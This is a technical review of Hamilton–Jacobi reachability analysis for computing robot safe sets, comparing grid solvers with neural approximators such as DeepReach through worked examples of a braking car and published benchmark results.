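# Approximating safe sets in high-dimensional control with function approximators and simulated rollouts

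## Safe sets, safety values and the cost of a grid

In control theory, a safe set is the set of states from which a controlled system can still avoid failure. The system might be a car, a drone or a robot arm holding an open bag of sweets, and failure is whatever the designer has ruled out, such as a collision or a spill. With a safe set, the designer can divide a hard control problem between two controllers. One pursues the task without regard for safety, and the other steps in only when the system is about to leave the safe set.

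Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis is the most general way to compute safe sets. It handles nonlinear motion, bounded disturbances and sets of any shape. It goes back to the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who studied games of pursuit at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. The standard method stores a number for every cell of a grid over all possible states. The grid becomes too large for a computer at about six state variables, while a common model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has ten. Researchers have therefore begun to replace the grid with neural networks trained on simulated episodes. In some recent work, the simulator is also a neural network, trained on camera images.

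### A car that cannot stop

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers enough to predict what the system does next. An *action*, or control, is an input that the controller can set at every time step, such as the force on the brakes. The *dynamics* are the rule f that gives the next state, f(s,a), when the controller takes action a in state s. A *disturbance* is an input that the controller does not choose, such as wind or another driver, and safety analysis assumes the worst one within given bounds. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) also count the model's errors as part of the disturbance.

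The designer also specifies the *failure set*, the states that already count as failures. A *margin function* l assigns each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. This number is usually the distance to the edge of the set, with a minus sign for states inside.

Now imagine a car that drives straight at a wall. Its state has two numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v, and the margin is simply l = d. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most a metres per second, every second. Stopping from speed v then takes v/a seconds and uses up v²/(2a) metres of road, so the smallest gap that the car can hope to keep is

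V = d − v²/(2a).

This is the car's *safety value*. In general, V is the smallest margin along the future path under the best possible control, and a negative V means no control can prevent failure.

With a = 4 m/s² and d = 10 m, a car travelling at 8 m/s needs 8 m to stop, so it stops 2 m short of the wall and V = 2 m. At 10 m/s it needs 12.5 m, so V = −2.5 m and it cannot avoid hitting the wall, even though its current margin l is +10 m. The highest safe speed at this distance is about 8.9 m/s.

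So the failure set and the *unsafe set* are different things. The failure set contains only the states in which the car is already in the wall. The unsafe set contains every state with negative V, which adds all the states that have not failed yet but must. The safe set is everything else. At 20 m/s the unsafe set reaches 50 m back from the wall, and at 40 m/s it reaches 200 m back, although the wall and the failure set have stayed where they were. Better brakes shrink it. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the same scenario with braking of up to 10 m/s², and with those brakes the car at 10 m/s would stop with five metres to spare. (The tutorial flips the sign, so that a positive number means doom. Papers in this field disagree about signs constantly.)

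They also use different names. Roboticists call the doomed states that have not yet failed "inevitable collision states". Mathematicians call the largest safe set the "viability kernel", and papers on reachability call the unsafe set a "backward reachable tube", because the computation grows it backward in time from the failure set. The clearest terms are perhaps those in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which calls the failure set the "actual" unsafe set and the set of doomed states the "effective" one.

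### Why the value is a minimum

V is a number of metres whose sign shows whether the car is doomed and whose size measures how much room is left. Isaacs preferred a numerical question to a yes-or-no one because it is easier to solve and its answer also settles the yes-or-no question. In a pursuit game, for example, "how close can the pursuer get?" can replace "can the pursuer catch the evader?", and the best strategies for the numerical game are also best for the original.

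V also has a property that makes it computable. The smallest margin along a path is either the margin right now or the smallest margin along the rest of the path, whichever is less. The controller can do nothing about the margin right now, but it can choose the action that leads to the best rest. Hence the recursion, here in the form that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use:

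V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }.

In this formula, a stands for any available action, no longer just the strongest braking. If there is a disturbance, each action is judged by the worst next state that the disturbance can produce. The disturbance is therefore chosen after the action and can depend on it, because a worst-case guarantee has to hold even for the gust that is worst for the chosen action.

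This formula resembles the one used in reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, but it has a minimum where the usual formula has a sum. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that a standard learner maximises the total reward along a path, whereas a reachability value records only the worst moment.

Adding up safety margins can rank paths differently from taking their minimum. Suppose one path has margins of 10, −1 and 10 metres at three successive moments, and another has margins of 3, 3 and 3. If the margins were added up like rewards, the first path would score 19 and the second 9, even though the first goes through the wall. Under the minimum, the first scores −1 and the second 3, so a large margin later cannot make up for a crash. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost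 Value Function* (2026) calls reachability objectives "inherently non-additive".

One could instead keep the sum and add a fixed penalty for every failure. A near miss then scores the same as a trajectory that stays far from danger, so the learner finds out about danger only by failing. Hsu and colleagues report that learning from such all-or-nothing penalties tends to be slow, and they point out that a continuous margin also provides information from episodes that nearly failed.

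The recursion does not determine V on its own, because setting V to a very negative constant everywhere also satisfies it. Grid solvers avoid this false solution by starting from V = l and working downward, while learning methods usually add a discount factor.

### Solving it by repeated sweeps

A grid solver divides the range of each state variable into evenly spaced points. Each combination of points is a cell, and the solver uses the margin l as the first guess at V in each cell. It then sweeps through the cells. At each one, it tries every action on a list, uses the dynamics to find the next state, and looks up V there, interpolating between neighbouring cells if that state falls between them. It keeps the largest of these values, or the cell's own margin if that is smaller. It repeats the sweep until the values stop changing.

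After one sweep a cell holds the best margin that the controller can guarantee over one step, after two sweeps the best over two steps, and so on. Here is what happens to the two cars above, with time steps of one second, a car that stays put once it has stopped, and no interpolation error:

| Sweeps completed | V at 10 m and 8 m/s | V at 10 m and 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 10 m |
| 1 | 4 m | 2 m |
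| 2 | 2 m | −2 m |
| 3 | 2 m | −2.5 m |
| 4 | 2 m | −2.5 m |

At first both cars look equally safe. Each sweep spreads the wall's effect one step further back through the grid, and only the second sweep shows that the faster car cannot avoid hitting the wall. Stopping before then would have left that car labeled safe, so a value computed over a short horizon errs by treating unsafe states as safe.

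Most serious grid solvers work with a continuous-time version of the recursion, a partial differential equation, but they still take the minimum. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) do this by replacing V in every cell with the smaller of its new and old values after each backward time step.

### Counting the cells

The method is simple and works on almost any dynamics, but the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points per axis, the car's two-variable grid has 10,201 cells. Three variables give about 1.03 million cells, six give about 10^12, and ten give about 10^20. At four bytes per number, the three-variable table takes about 4 megabytes, the six-variable table about 4 terabytes, and the ten-variable table about 440 million terabytes. The solver also has to visit every cell on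 every sweep.

A coarser grid with ten points per axis still has ten billion cells in ten dimensions. Its points are also more than two metres apart across 20 m of road, which is wider than the gap the car at 8 m/s had left.

Published timings also show run time rising steeply with the number of variables, even on coarser grids. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, ran their grid library on a 16-thread desktop processor. A three-variable problem took 0.56 seconds with 100 points per axis, a four-variable problem took 19 seconds with 60, and a six-variable problem took 24 hours with 25. They regard six variables as the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, mention attempts at seven variables on a very coarse grid, where numerical errors accumulated quickly.

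Hardware and code have improved greatly since then, but the limit on the number of variables has hardly moved. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016) reported 12.7 hours and 97 gigabytes of memory for a full four-variable computation with 100 points per axis. Ten years later, Weekly and Bayen's solver finishes a different four-variable problem with 51 points per axis in 0.22 seconds on one workstation graphics card. It solves a standard three-variable problem in about 9 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the whole safe set inside a robot's control loop. But Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants". Even if the time grows only in proportion to the number of cells, the 0.22 seconds become about ten minutes at six variables and more than 120 years at ten.

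This is why estimates of the limit from different years are similar. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, called problems with about five dimensions intractable. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six.

Before neural networks, engineers had several ways to avoid the grid, each with limitations. Ellipsoids and polytopes (solids with flat faces) fix the shape of the set in advance and suit linear dynamics, sum-of-squares optimisation needs polynomial dynamics, and decomposition needs a system that splits into smaller ones. Decomposition is the most attractive when it applies. If a six-variable system consists of two independent three-variable halves, two grids of a million cells each replace one of a trillion, and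 Chen and Tomlin showed that the answer can still be exact. Bansal and colleagues describe a related technique that handles a ten-variable quadrotor model. If the parts are not fully independent, treating the variables that link them as disturbances keeps the guarantee but overestimates the unsafe set.

### Safety filters and the two kinds of error

Once V is available, deriving a controller from it takes little extra work. In every state, this controller, the *safety policy*, takes the action that leads to the highest V. For the car, this means braking as hard as possible. The recursion guarantees that the best next state never has a lower V than the present one, provided there are no disturbances beyond those in the model. For example, when the car brakes fully from 8 m/s, its V stays at 2 m until it stops.

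A *safety filter* lets another controller act while V stays above a threshold, and otherwise applies the safety policy. The other controller can be a human driver, a planner or a neural network that nobody fully understands, since the filter uses only the state and the proposed action. Hsu and colleagues show that a filter built on the exact, largest safe set is as permissive as a filter can be, because it overrides only actions that would take the system out of that set.

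Real filters usually need a threshold somewhat above zero. If a filter checks the car's present state ten times a second, a car moving at 8.9 m/s covers almost 0.9 m between checks, so a filter that waits for V to reach zero may act too late. With a threshold of 1 m and the wall 10 m away, the filter would take over at about 8.5 m/s. Switching back and forth at the threshold can also make the motion jerky, and Hsu and colleagues discuss gentler filters that blend the two controllers.

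All of this assumes that V is correct. An approximate V can mislabel a state in two ways. A *false safe* error labels an unsafe state safe, and a *false unsafe* error labels a safe state unsafe. Errors in V are most harmful near the boundary, where V is close to zero and a small error can change its sign.

Suppose a fitted formula for V is off by half a metre, the wall is again 10 m away, and a filter brakes when the formula gives a value below zero. At 5 m/s the true V is almost 7 m, so the error does not change the filter's decision. At 9.1 m/s the true V is −0.35 m. If the formula is half a metre too high, it gives +0.15 m and the filter does not brake. Even full braking from that instant would lead to an impact at about 1.7 m/s, and any delay makes the impact harder. At 8.8 m/s the true V is +0.32 m. If the formula is half a metre too low, it gives −0.18 m and the filter brakes unnecessarily.

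Labelling an unsafe state as safe is the worse error, because it leads to a crash rather than a delay. By the time anyone notices the mistake, by definition no later action can rescue the system. This is a strong reason to prefer a cautious V, but too much caution makes a robot less useful. Hsu and colleagues remark that parked robots are perfectly safe, and they recall prototype self-driving cars that gave up on merging into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp. A filter that labels too many safe states as unsafe produces the same behaviour, and its owner will eventually switch it off.

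Grids make both errors too. When Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established one on a four-variable pursuit problem, their unsafe set was about 7% smaller. Most of the gap came from two numerical settings, including the treatment of the grid's outer edge. When both settings were matched, the cell counts agreed to within 0.6%. A grid solution used as ground truth therefore deserves a little suspicion, though far less than an untested neural network does. The 2026 dissertation on robot navigation warns that a low average error at sampled states guarantees nothing about the states between them.

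Beyond six variables there is usually no grid solution to compare with, so researchers start simulations in states that a method has labelled safe, run the safety policy and count the collisions. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports this test for a ten-variable quadrotor flying among spheres, in three settings. DeepReach, the neural solver from Bansal and Tomlin, labelled almost every safe state as safe, but also some states from which its own policy crashed. Between 0.10% and 13.2% of its simulated flights ended in a collision, depending on the setting. The paper's own method reduced this to between 0.004% and 0.16%. The comparison also includes a deliberately useless baseline that labels a state safe only if the drone cannot reach an obstacle from it. This baseline never collides, so a collision rate means little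 without a count of the safe states that a method misses. The new method recovered 99.5% of the reference safe set with sparse obstacles, but only 79% with dense ones.

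## What a function approximator stores in place of a grid

For the car driving at the wall, the formula d − v²/(2a) gives the safety value at every distance and speed, so the grid of 10,201 numbers is unnecessary. Nobody can derive such a formula by hand for a quadrotor. A *function approximator* is a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and a computer adjusts the parameters until the output is close to a target function. Thousands of parameters, or perhaps a million, might then replace 10^20 grid cells.

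V is not the only function worth fitting. Here are the main options, for the car at 10 m and 10 m/s:

| Stored function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Safety value | State | −2.5 m |
| Classifier | State | "Unsafe" |
| Boundary | Distance to the wall | Highest safe speed, 8.9 m/s |
| Safety policy | State | Brake as hard as possible |
| Reachable-set predictor | A set of starting states and a time | A region that should contain the car at that time |

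A fitted V gives a user the most information because it supplies a label and a margin, and its slope determines the safest action. But the slope can be badly wrong even where V is nearly right, and the safety policy then chooses poor actions.

A classifier solves an easier problem because it only labels each state. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues train networks to do this and report that each query takes constant time and memory, although some labels may be wrong. A filter can't use a label alone to intervene one metre early, because the label is the same for a state that is barely safe and one that is far from danger.

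*VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) stores only the boundary of the safe set. For a robot arm, its network takes the joint positions and the direction of motion and returns the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within its limits. This works because a slower motion in the same direction is also safe, provided the motors can hold the arm up against gravity. The function has one variable fewer than V. An optimiser finds each training example by raising the starting speed until no safe stop remains, so every example lies on the boundary. On a single pendulum, the network's typical error was 0.02 rad/s, against 0.05 for a classifier and 0.39 for a network fitted recursively, one backward step at a time. Each round of the recursive method relied on the previous round's network, so the errors accumulated.

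Each of these functions describes one arrangement of obstacles. If a warehouse changes its floor plan, V changes too, and neural solvers like DeepReach need minutes to hours to fit it again, according to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*. Some recent work therefore fits the map from an obstacle layout to its whole value function. *HJRNO* (2025) does this with 100 random obstacle shapes for training and 50 for testing. Pairs of obstacles need their own training examples, since a car that can dodge either one may be unable to dodge both. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) trains on examples that pair each layout with its exact V. Someone has to compute each exact V first, so the method avoids refitting for every new layout but does not by itself extend to systems with more than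 six variables.

### Predicting where a system will go

V indicates whether any control can avoid failure. *NeuReach* (Sun and Mitra, 2022) instead predicts where a system will go under its existing controller, using a simulator supplied by the user. By default, the tool draws 100 sets of starting states, simulates 10 trajectories from each set and picks 100 moments along every trajectory, which gives 100,000 examples from only 1,000 simulations.

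The network takes a starting set and a time and returns the shape of an ellipsoid, which the tool centres on a trajectory simulated from the middle of the starting set. During training, each simulated state outside its ellipsoid adds to the loss. The ellipsoid's volume also adds to the loss, because otherwise the network could minimise the loss by returning an enormous ellipsoid.

For a quadrotor with eight state variables, a trained network takes about 0.3 milliseconds per query, which is fast enough to check plans during flight. The plan looks safe if the ellipsoids don't overlap the failure set. If they do, this controller may fail, but the user still doesn't know whether a better one could have avoided failure.

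Sun and Mitra compared NeuReach with DryVR, an older tool, on the same data. The quadrotor's predicted sets had a total volume of about 374 with NeuReach and more than a million with DryVR, and both tools missed about 2% of the simulated states. Sun and Mitra also report that they verified safety on a model of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, but "verified" is too strong a word because 2.5% of the simulated states in that benchmark fell outside the predicted ellipsoids.

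They also prove a bound on the miss rate, averaged over random starting sets and times, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular start. The bound is also very loose. With the default settings and roughly 5,000 parameters, one term is more than 2,000 times a constant that measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. Unless that constant is tiny, the bound exceeds 100%.

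### Support vectors and small networks

Researchers have been fitting safe sets with function approximators for about twenty years. The earlier grid method starts with every grid point outside the failure set, deletes each point from which no action leads back into the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Chapel and Deffuant (2006), in *SVM Viability Controller Active Learning*, kept this loop but after every round fitted a *support vector machine*, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it.

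The boundary is then a formula, so a gradient search can find an action that keeps the system inside the safe set without trying every action on a list. In *Approximating Viability Kernels With Support Vector Machines*, Deffuant, Chapel and Martin (2007) established conditions under which such a method converges to the true safe set, and pointed out that the gradient search avoids computation that grows exponentially with the number of control variables. The state variables remained a problem because the training points still came from a grid.

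In 2006, researchers were already training neural networks on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and on simulated rollouts, though only for problems small enough to solve on a grid. In *Neural approximation of PDE solutions*, Djeridane and Lygeros (2006) fitted a small network to the equation at random states, for a two-variable problem of keeping an aircraft within its flight limits. In *A Neural Approximation to Continuous Time Reachability Computations*, Niarchos and Lygeros (2006) drew random starting states, tried random sequences of extreme controls from each, and trained a network on the result of the best attempt.

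### Storing the policy and simulating the rest

Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, do not store V at all. They store the safety policy and recover V by simulation. Their method needs dynamics in which each input has an effect proportional to its size, as a force or a turning rate usually does. The best setting of each input is then always one of its two extremes, so the policy only has to choose between minimum and maximum for each input. The algorithm works backward from the end of the time horizon:

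1. Draw random states, 200,000 of them for problems with four or more variables.
2. From each state, simulate one short time step with every input at its minimum. Let the classifiers from earlier rounds, which cover the later time steps, steer for the rest of the horizon, and record the outcome.
3. Return to the same state and switch one input to its maximum. If the outcome improves, label that input "maximum" for this state, and otherwise "minimum". Repeat this for each input separately.
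4. Train one small network per input on these labels.
5. Move one time step further back and start again.

The algorithm labels the inputs of any disturbance in the same way, but looks for the worse outcome. To find a state's safety value, the user simulates the stored policy from that state and takes the smallest margin along the path. Each query therefore requires a full simulation.

The networks have two hidden layers of 20 units each. Rubies-Royo and colleagues put their size at about 10 kilobytes, compared with about 10 gigabytes for a dense four-variable grid. The grid was faster with two variables, taking 20 seconds while the classifiers took 10 minutes. With four variables, the grid took three days and the classifiers took 30 minutes. The classifiers took about an hour on problems with six and seven variables.

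The method also guarantees that the margin a learned policy achieves in simulation is never higher than the true V, because no policy can do better than the best one. If the simulator is exact, the method can therefore err only by labeling safe states unsafe over the simulated horizon. The guarantee fails if the disturbance is learned too, because a learned disturbance may be weaker than the worst one, which can make the simulated margin too high. Rubies-Royo and colleagues used a learned disturbance in a test on a small real quadrotor. The drone stayed well within the predicted tracking error, but the guarantee did not apply.

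### Does the cost depend on the number of variables?

Every variable adds to a grid's computational requirements, even an irrelevant one. Bansal and Tomlin claim that DeepReach's requirements scale with the complexity of V rather than the number of variables, and *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) repeats the claim.

The best evidence comes from a chase between two vehicles. The problem has three variables when one vehicle's position and heading are measured relative to the other, and six when each vehicle's are recorded separately. DeepReach trained for 16 hours on the first version and 17 on the second, and the mean squared error rose only from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. The training times were similar because both runs used the same number of training steps. But both versions describe the same chase, and the three extra variables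 only record its location and orientation on the map, which don't affect who gets caught. The test therefore shows that DeepReach can handle irrelevant variables with little extra training time or error, which is an advantage over a grid, but it doesn't show the same for variables that affect the outcome.

Some fitted methods lack even this advantage. When Chapel and Deffuant added two variables that never change to a two-variable problem, the number of training points rose from at most 234 to as many as 51,370, even though the four-variable grid was coarser.

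Two studies offer some evidence on variables that do matter. Djeridane and Lygeros wrote in *Approximate Viability using Quasi-Random Samples and a Neural Network Classifier* (2008) that the number of samples they needed grows only polynomially with dimension. They used 16,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 200,000 samples for problems with two, three, four and five variables. The growth factors are 1.6, 2 and 4, whereas under polynomial growth they would normally shrink. Four data points are too few to settle the matter, but these count against the claim. With five variables, the network still needed about 12 times fewer points than a grid. La Rocca and colleagues saw their error rise from 0.02 to 0.08 to 0.18 rad/s with two, four and six variables, and they concede that their method's complexity "still scales exponentially".

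Many robot problems have a low-dimensional structure, which may make them easier to approximate. A drone's position, for example, matters only in relation to nearby obstacles. Bansal and Tomlin suggest that such structure explains why DeepReach worked with nine and ten variables, but they don't expect the method to avoid exponential scaling in general. Berger and Abraham (2024), in *RAnGE*, say that larger problems often have more complex value functions and take longer to learn, but that the growth is slower than exponential. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) still refers only to mitigating the problem.

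A counting argument shows that no method can avoid the exponential growth in storage for every problem. Dividing each of ten axes into ten pieces gives ten billion cells. If each cell could be safe or unsafe independently of its neighbours, describing the safe set would take ten billion bits, while a network with a million 32-bit parameters holds 32 million. Real robots are much more regular than this, but it is hard to know in advance how regular a new one will be.

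A high dimension count can be misleading. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists a result with 112 state variables, but that state is based on lidar (laser distance readings), and neighbouring beams often hit the same object, so their readings are often correlated.

### Kinks

Even a simple V is often not smooth. Suppose a car is heading for a post and can swerve left or right. V is the larger of the two resulting margins, so it has a kink where they are equal. Let y be the car's sideways offset from the post in metres, and let V = |y| − 0.1, so that the car cannot avoid the post only when it is within 10 cm of the centre line. A smooth fit might replace |y| with √(y² + 0.04), which is only 2 cm too high at y = 1. But at y = 0 it gives V = +0.1 instead of −0.1, so the unsafe strip disappears.

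A narrow gap between two posts produces the opposite error. In the gap, V is the smaller of two margins, say 0.1 − |y|, and the same rounding lowers its value in the middle from 0.1 to −0.1, so the gap looks closed. Smoothing therefore tends to cause false safe errors where the controller can choose between escapes, and false unsafe errors where it must avoid two dangers at once.

Rounding also distorts the slope of V. In front of the single post, the right action is to swerve hard in either direction, but the rounded V is flat there, so its slope doesn't indicate either one. Piecewise-linear networks can represent a kink exactly, but Bansal and Tomlin found that they fitted V much worse overall.

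### Most of the volume is near the boundary

Shrinking the radius of an n-dimensional ball by 5% reduces its volume to 0.95ⁿ of the original, so the outer shell holds 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the volume. That is 14% in 3 dimensions, 40% in 10 and 87% in 40.

Suppose the safe set is a ball of radius 1 and V is the distance to its surface. A fitted V that is 0.05 too low everywhere labels 14% of the safe states unsafe in 3 dimensions and 87% in 40. If it is 0.05 too high, the set labelled safe in 40 dimensions is seven times as large as the true one, so about 86% of the states in it are actually unsafe.

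Real safe sets are not balls, and robots don't visit all states equally often. Low-dimensional structure also reduces the share of the safe set that is mislabeled. If only three of the 40 variables affect safety, and the safe set is a ball in those three, an error of 0.05 on the low side mislabels only 14% of it.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Training usually minimises an error averaged over random states, most often the mean squared error, but a safety filter depends on the error near the boundary of the safe set. Suppose a fitted V is exact in 99.9% of states and one metre too high in the rest. Its root-mean-square error is only about 3 cm. But if those remaining states all lie just outside the safe set, with a true V between −1 m and zero, the filter classifies them all as safe.

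Random sampling can also miss a bad region altogether. In ten dimensions, a cube one tenth as wide as the state space along each axis holds one ten-billionth of the volume. Bansal and Tomlin drew 65,000 states at each of 100,000 main training steps, or 6.5 billion in total, so there is about an even chance that none would land in a given cube of this size. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) criticises DeepReach's data inefficiency and samples at the boundary instead.

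Because the true V is unknown, many methods measure how badly the fitted function violates the equation that V should satisfy, and never measure the error in V itself. *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a related class of control equations with random noise, the average violation can be arbitrarily small while the error in the solution is arbitrarily large. For the mean squared violation, the counterexample works in eight or more dimensions.

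They recommend minimising the worst violation instead. Each training step searches for the points where the violation is largest, then adjusts the network to reduce it there. The theorem does not carry over directly to safety values, because their equations add up costs over time whereas a safety value takes a minimum, but it is still a good reason to distrust a low training loss. The method works only if the search finds the worst points, which gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

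## Training a network on the reachability equation

The car's safety value V satisfies an equation at every distance and speed, and a computer can check whether a network's output satisfies that equation without knowing the correct value. A network can therefore learn V even when no grid solver can supply examples. The computer measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at random states, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

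### The equation

A grid solver's recursion links the value now to the value one time step later. As the steps become shorter, the recursion turns into the *Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality*:

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x).

Here x is the state, t is the current time and T is the end of the time horizon. V(x,t) is the smallest margin reached between times t and T under the best control. The *terminal condition* is that V equals the present margin at time T, since no time remains.

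H is the *Hamiltonian*, the rate at which V changes because the state is moving:

H = max over controls, min over disturbances of ∇V · f.

In continuous time, f gives the velocity of the state instead of the next state, and ∇V lists the slopes of V, one for each state variable. The controller picks the action that raises V fastest, and the disturbance takes the value that lowers V fastest. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes at a fixed state as the remaining time shrinks. The sum ∂V/∂t + H is therefore the total rate of change of V along the path these choices produce.

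For the minimum to be zero, neither ∂V/∂t + H nor l − V can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If V is below l, the most dangerous moment is still to come, and V stays constant along the best path until then. If V equals l, the most dangerous moment is now, and V can rise afterwards, as it does when the car is backing away from the wall.

Consider again the car with brakes of 4 m/s², and let r = T − t be the time remaining. If the car brakes fully and has not stopped by time T, then V = d − vr + 2r². At 10 m and 10 m/s, V is 10 m with no time left, 2 m with one second left and −2 m with two, which matches the grid solver's sweeps. V also satisfies the equation. With d and v fixed, V changes by v − 4r per second as time passes. Braking changes the distance by −v and the speed by −4 m/s each second, so H = −v + 4r, and the two rates sum to zero.

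### Turning the equation into a loss

Suppose a network has learned V = d − vr, which ignores the brakes. Then ∂V/∂t is v and H is still −v + 4r, so their sum is 4r. At 10 m/s with one second left, the sum is 4 and l − V is 10. The smaller of the two is 4, but it should be 0. This discrepancy, called the *residual*, shows that the formula is wrong even if nobody knows that the true value is 2 m.

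Computing the residual requires the slopes of the network's output, which standard software calculates exactly. It also requires the best control and the worst disturbance. For most mechanical systems, each input's best setting is again one of its two extremes, and the slopes of V determine which.

Networks trained on the residual of an equation are called *physics-informed neural networks*. DeepReach applied the idea to reachability problems too large for a grid. Its loss combines the average residual at random states and times with the average gap between V and l at time T. The second term rules out the false solution in which V is a very negative constant.

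Bansal and Tomlin first train the network on the terminal condition alone, for 10,000 steps in their smallest problem. They then add the residual and sample times close to T, gradually extending the range back to the start over another 100,000 steps. This *time curriculum* follows the order of the grid solver's sweeps, because the value at any time depends on the values at later times. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) removed the curriculum from a later version of the method and tested it on three harder problems. The verified safe set vanished in two of them.

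The choice of *activation function*, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input, matters too. The common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with slopes that are constant within each piece and jump between pieces. DeepReach uses sine functions, which make the network's slopes vary smoothly. The slopes need to be accurate because they enter the training loss through H and later determine the safety policy.

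### How accurate is DeepReach?

The standard test, Air3D, is the three-variable pursuit problem. Both vehicles drive at 0.75 m/s and can turn at up to 3 radians per second. They collide if they come within 25 cm of each other during a one-second chase. The boundary of the unsafe set has an almost exact formula.

DeepReach's mean squared error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ against this formula and 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ against a grid solution with 101 points per axis. The second figure corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01, compared with a collision distance of 0.25. The volume error, which counts both states wrongly labeled safe and states wrongly labeled unsafe, was 0.43%. With ReLU or either of two other common activation functions, the mean squared error was about ten times larger.

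*HJRNO* lists 0.05 seconds for a grid solution of Air3D with 50 points per axis, against DeepReach's 16 hours of training, so the test is only a check on accuracy. The reason to use DeepReach is to solve larger problems, and there the evidence is thinner:

| State variables | Problem | Training time | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pursuit, relative positions | 16 hours | Boundary formula and grid |
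| 6 | Pursuit, separate positions | 17 hours | Same formula, after conversion to relative positions |
| 9 | One pursuer, two evaders | 20 hours | None |
| 10 | Two cars passing a stranded one | 25 hours | None |

For the nine-variable problem, Bansal and Tomlin compared their unsafe set with the one found by analysing each pair of vehicles separately. Pairwise analysis misses some unsafe states because an evader can escape the pursuer but then hit the other evader. DeepReach found additional such states. The evaders collided in a simulated chase that started from one of them, and narrowly escaped in another that started just outside the unsafe set. For the ten-variable problem, the evidence is a few simulated drives in which the safety policy prevented a crash.

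Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, tested the nine-variable problem more thoroughly. They trained several networks, simulated 100,000 random starting states with each one, and counted how often the outcome contradicted the network's label. With DeepReach's all-sine design, the two disagreed for 19% of the states. At least one state that ended in a collision had a learned value of 0.55, when it should have been negative.

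The 19% includes both kinds of error, so it isn't a collision rate. The pursuer also followed the learned V, and a weak pursuer can let evaders escape from unsafe states. Even so, 19% is much higher than the 0.43% on Air3D, and two well-chosen chases could not have revealed it.

Sine functions also had a smaller advantage here. An all-ReLU network had a contradiction rate of 23.5%. Wang and Wu argue that sine networks represent slopes better but are harder to train, so they tried mixing sine and ReLU. An all-sine network with one extra layer had the lowest rate, 18.4%. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so the half-point improvement may be noise.

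### Building in the terminal condition

DeepReach has to balance the two parts of its loss, and an error in the terminal condition spreads to all earlier times. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the problem by writing

V = l + (T − t)·O,

where O is the output of the network. At time T the factor T − t is zero, so V equals l whatever the network's parameters are. Only the residual remains in the loss, and there is nothing left to balance.

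For the braking car, d − vr + 2r² equals d + r(−v + 2r), so the network only has to learn O = −v + 2r, which is linear in speed and time. It no longer has to learn the margin function, which can be complicated in a room full of obstacles.

One weakness of the new form is that ∂V/∂t equals −O at time T, so a randomly initialised network starts training with random rates of change. Singh and colleagues therefore first train O towards zero at time T. The correct value of O is usually not zero (for the car it is −v), but starting near zero is less erratic than starting from random values.

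They compared the methods by the size of the verified safe set, as a share of the state space and averaged over five training runs:

| Problem | State variables | Grid solution | DeepReach | Built-in terminal condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel, a simple model of walking | 2 | Yes | 44.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot among five obstacles | 5 | Coarse | 41.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | None | 0.4% | 33.4% |
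| Three aircraft | 9 | None | 62.3% | 68.6% |

(The wheel and the rocket have to reach a target, so their sets contain the states from which they can do so.)

The factor T − t is essential. Singh and colleagues also tried V = l + O, which makes the network learn the difference from l but does not force that difference to be zero at time T. This version verified only 11.7% for the rocket and did worse than the original DeepReach for the aircraft.

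In the bicycle problem, the verified sets from DeepReach and the new version differed by 20 percentage points, although the two methods captured similar shares of the unsafe volume in the grid solution (92% and 95%). Singh and colleagues suggest that the narrow gaps between obstacles caused the difference, since a large error there forces a large correction everywhere.

### What the convergence theory proves

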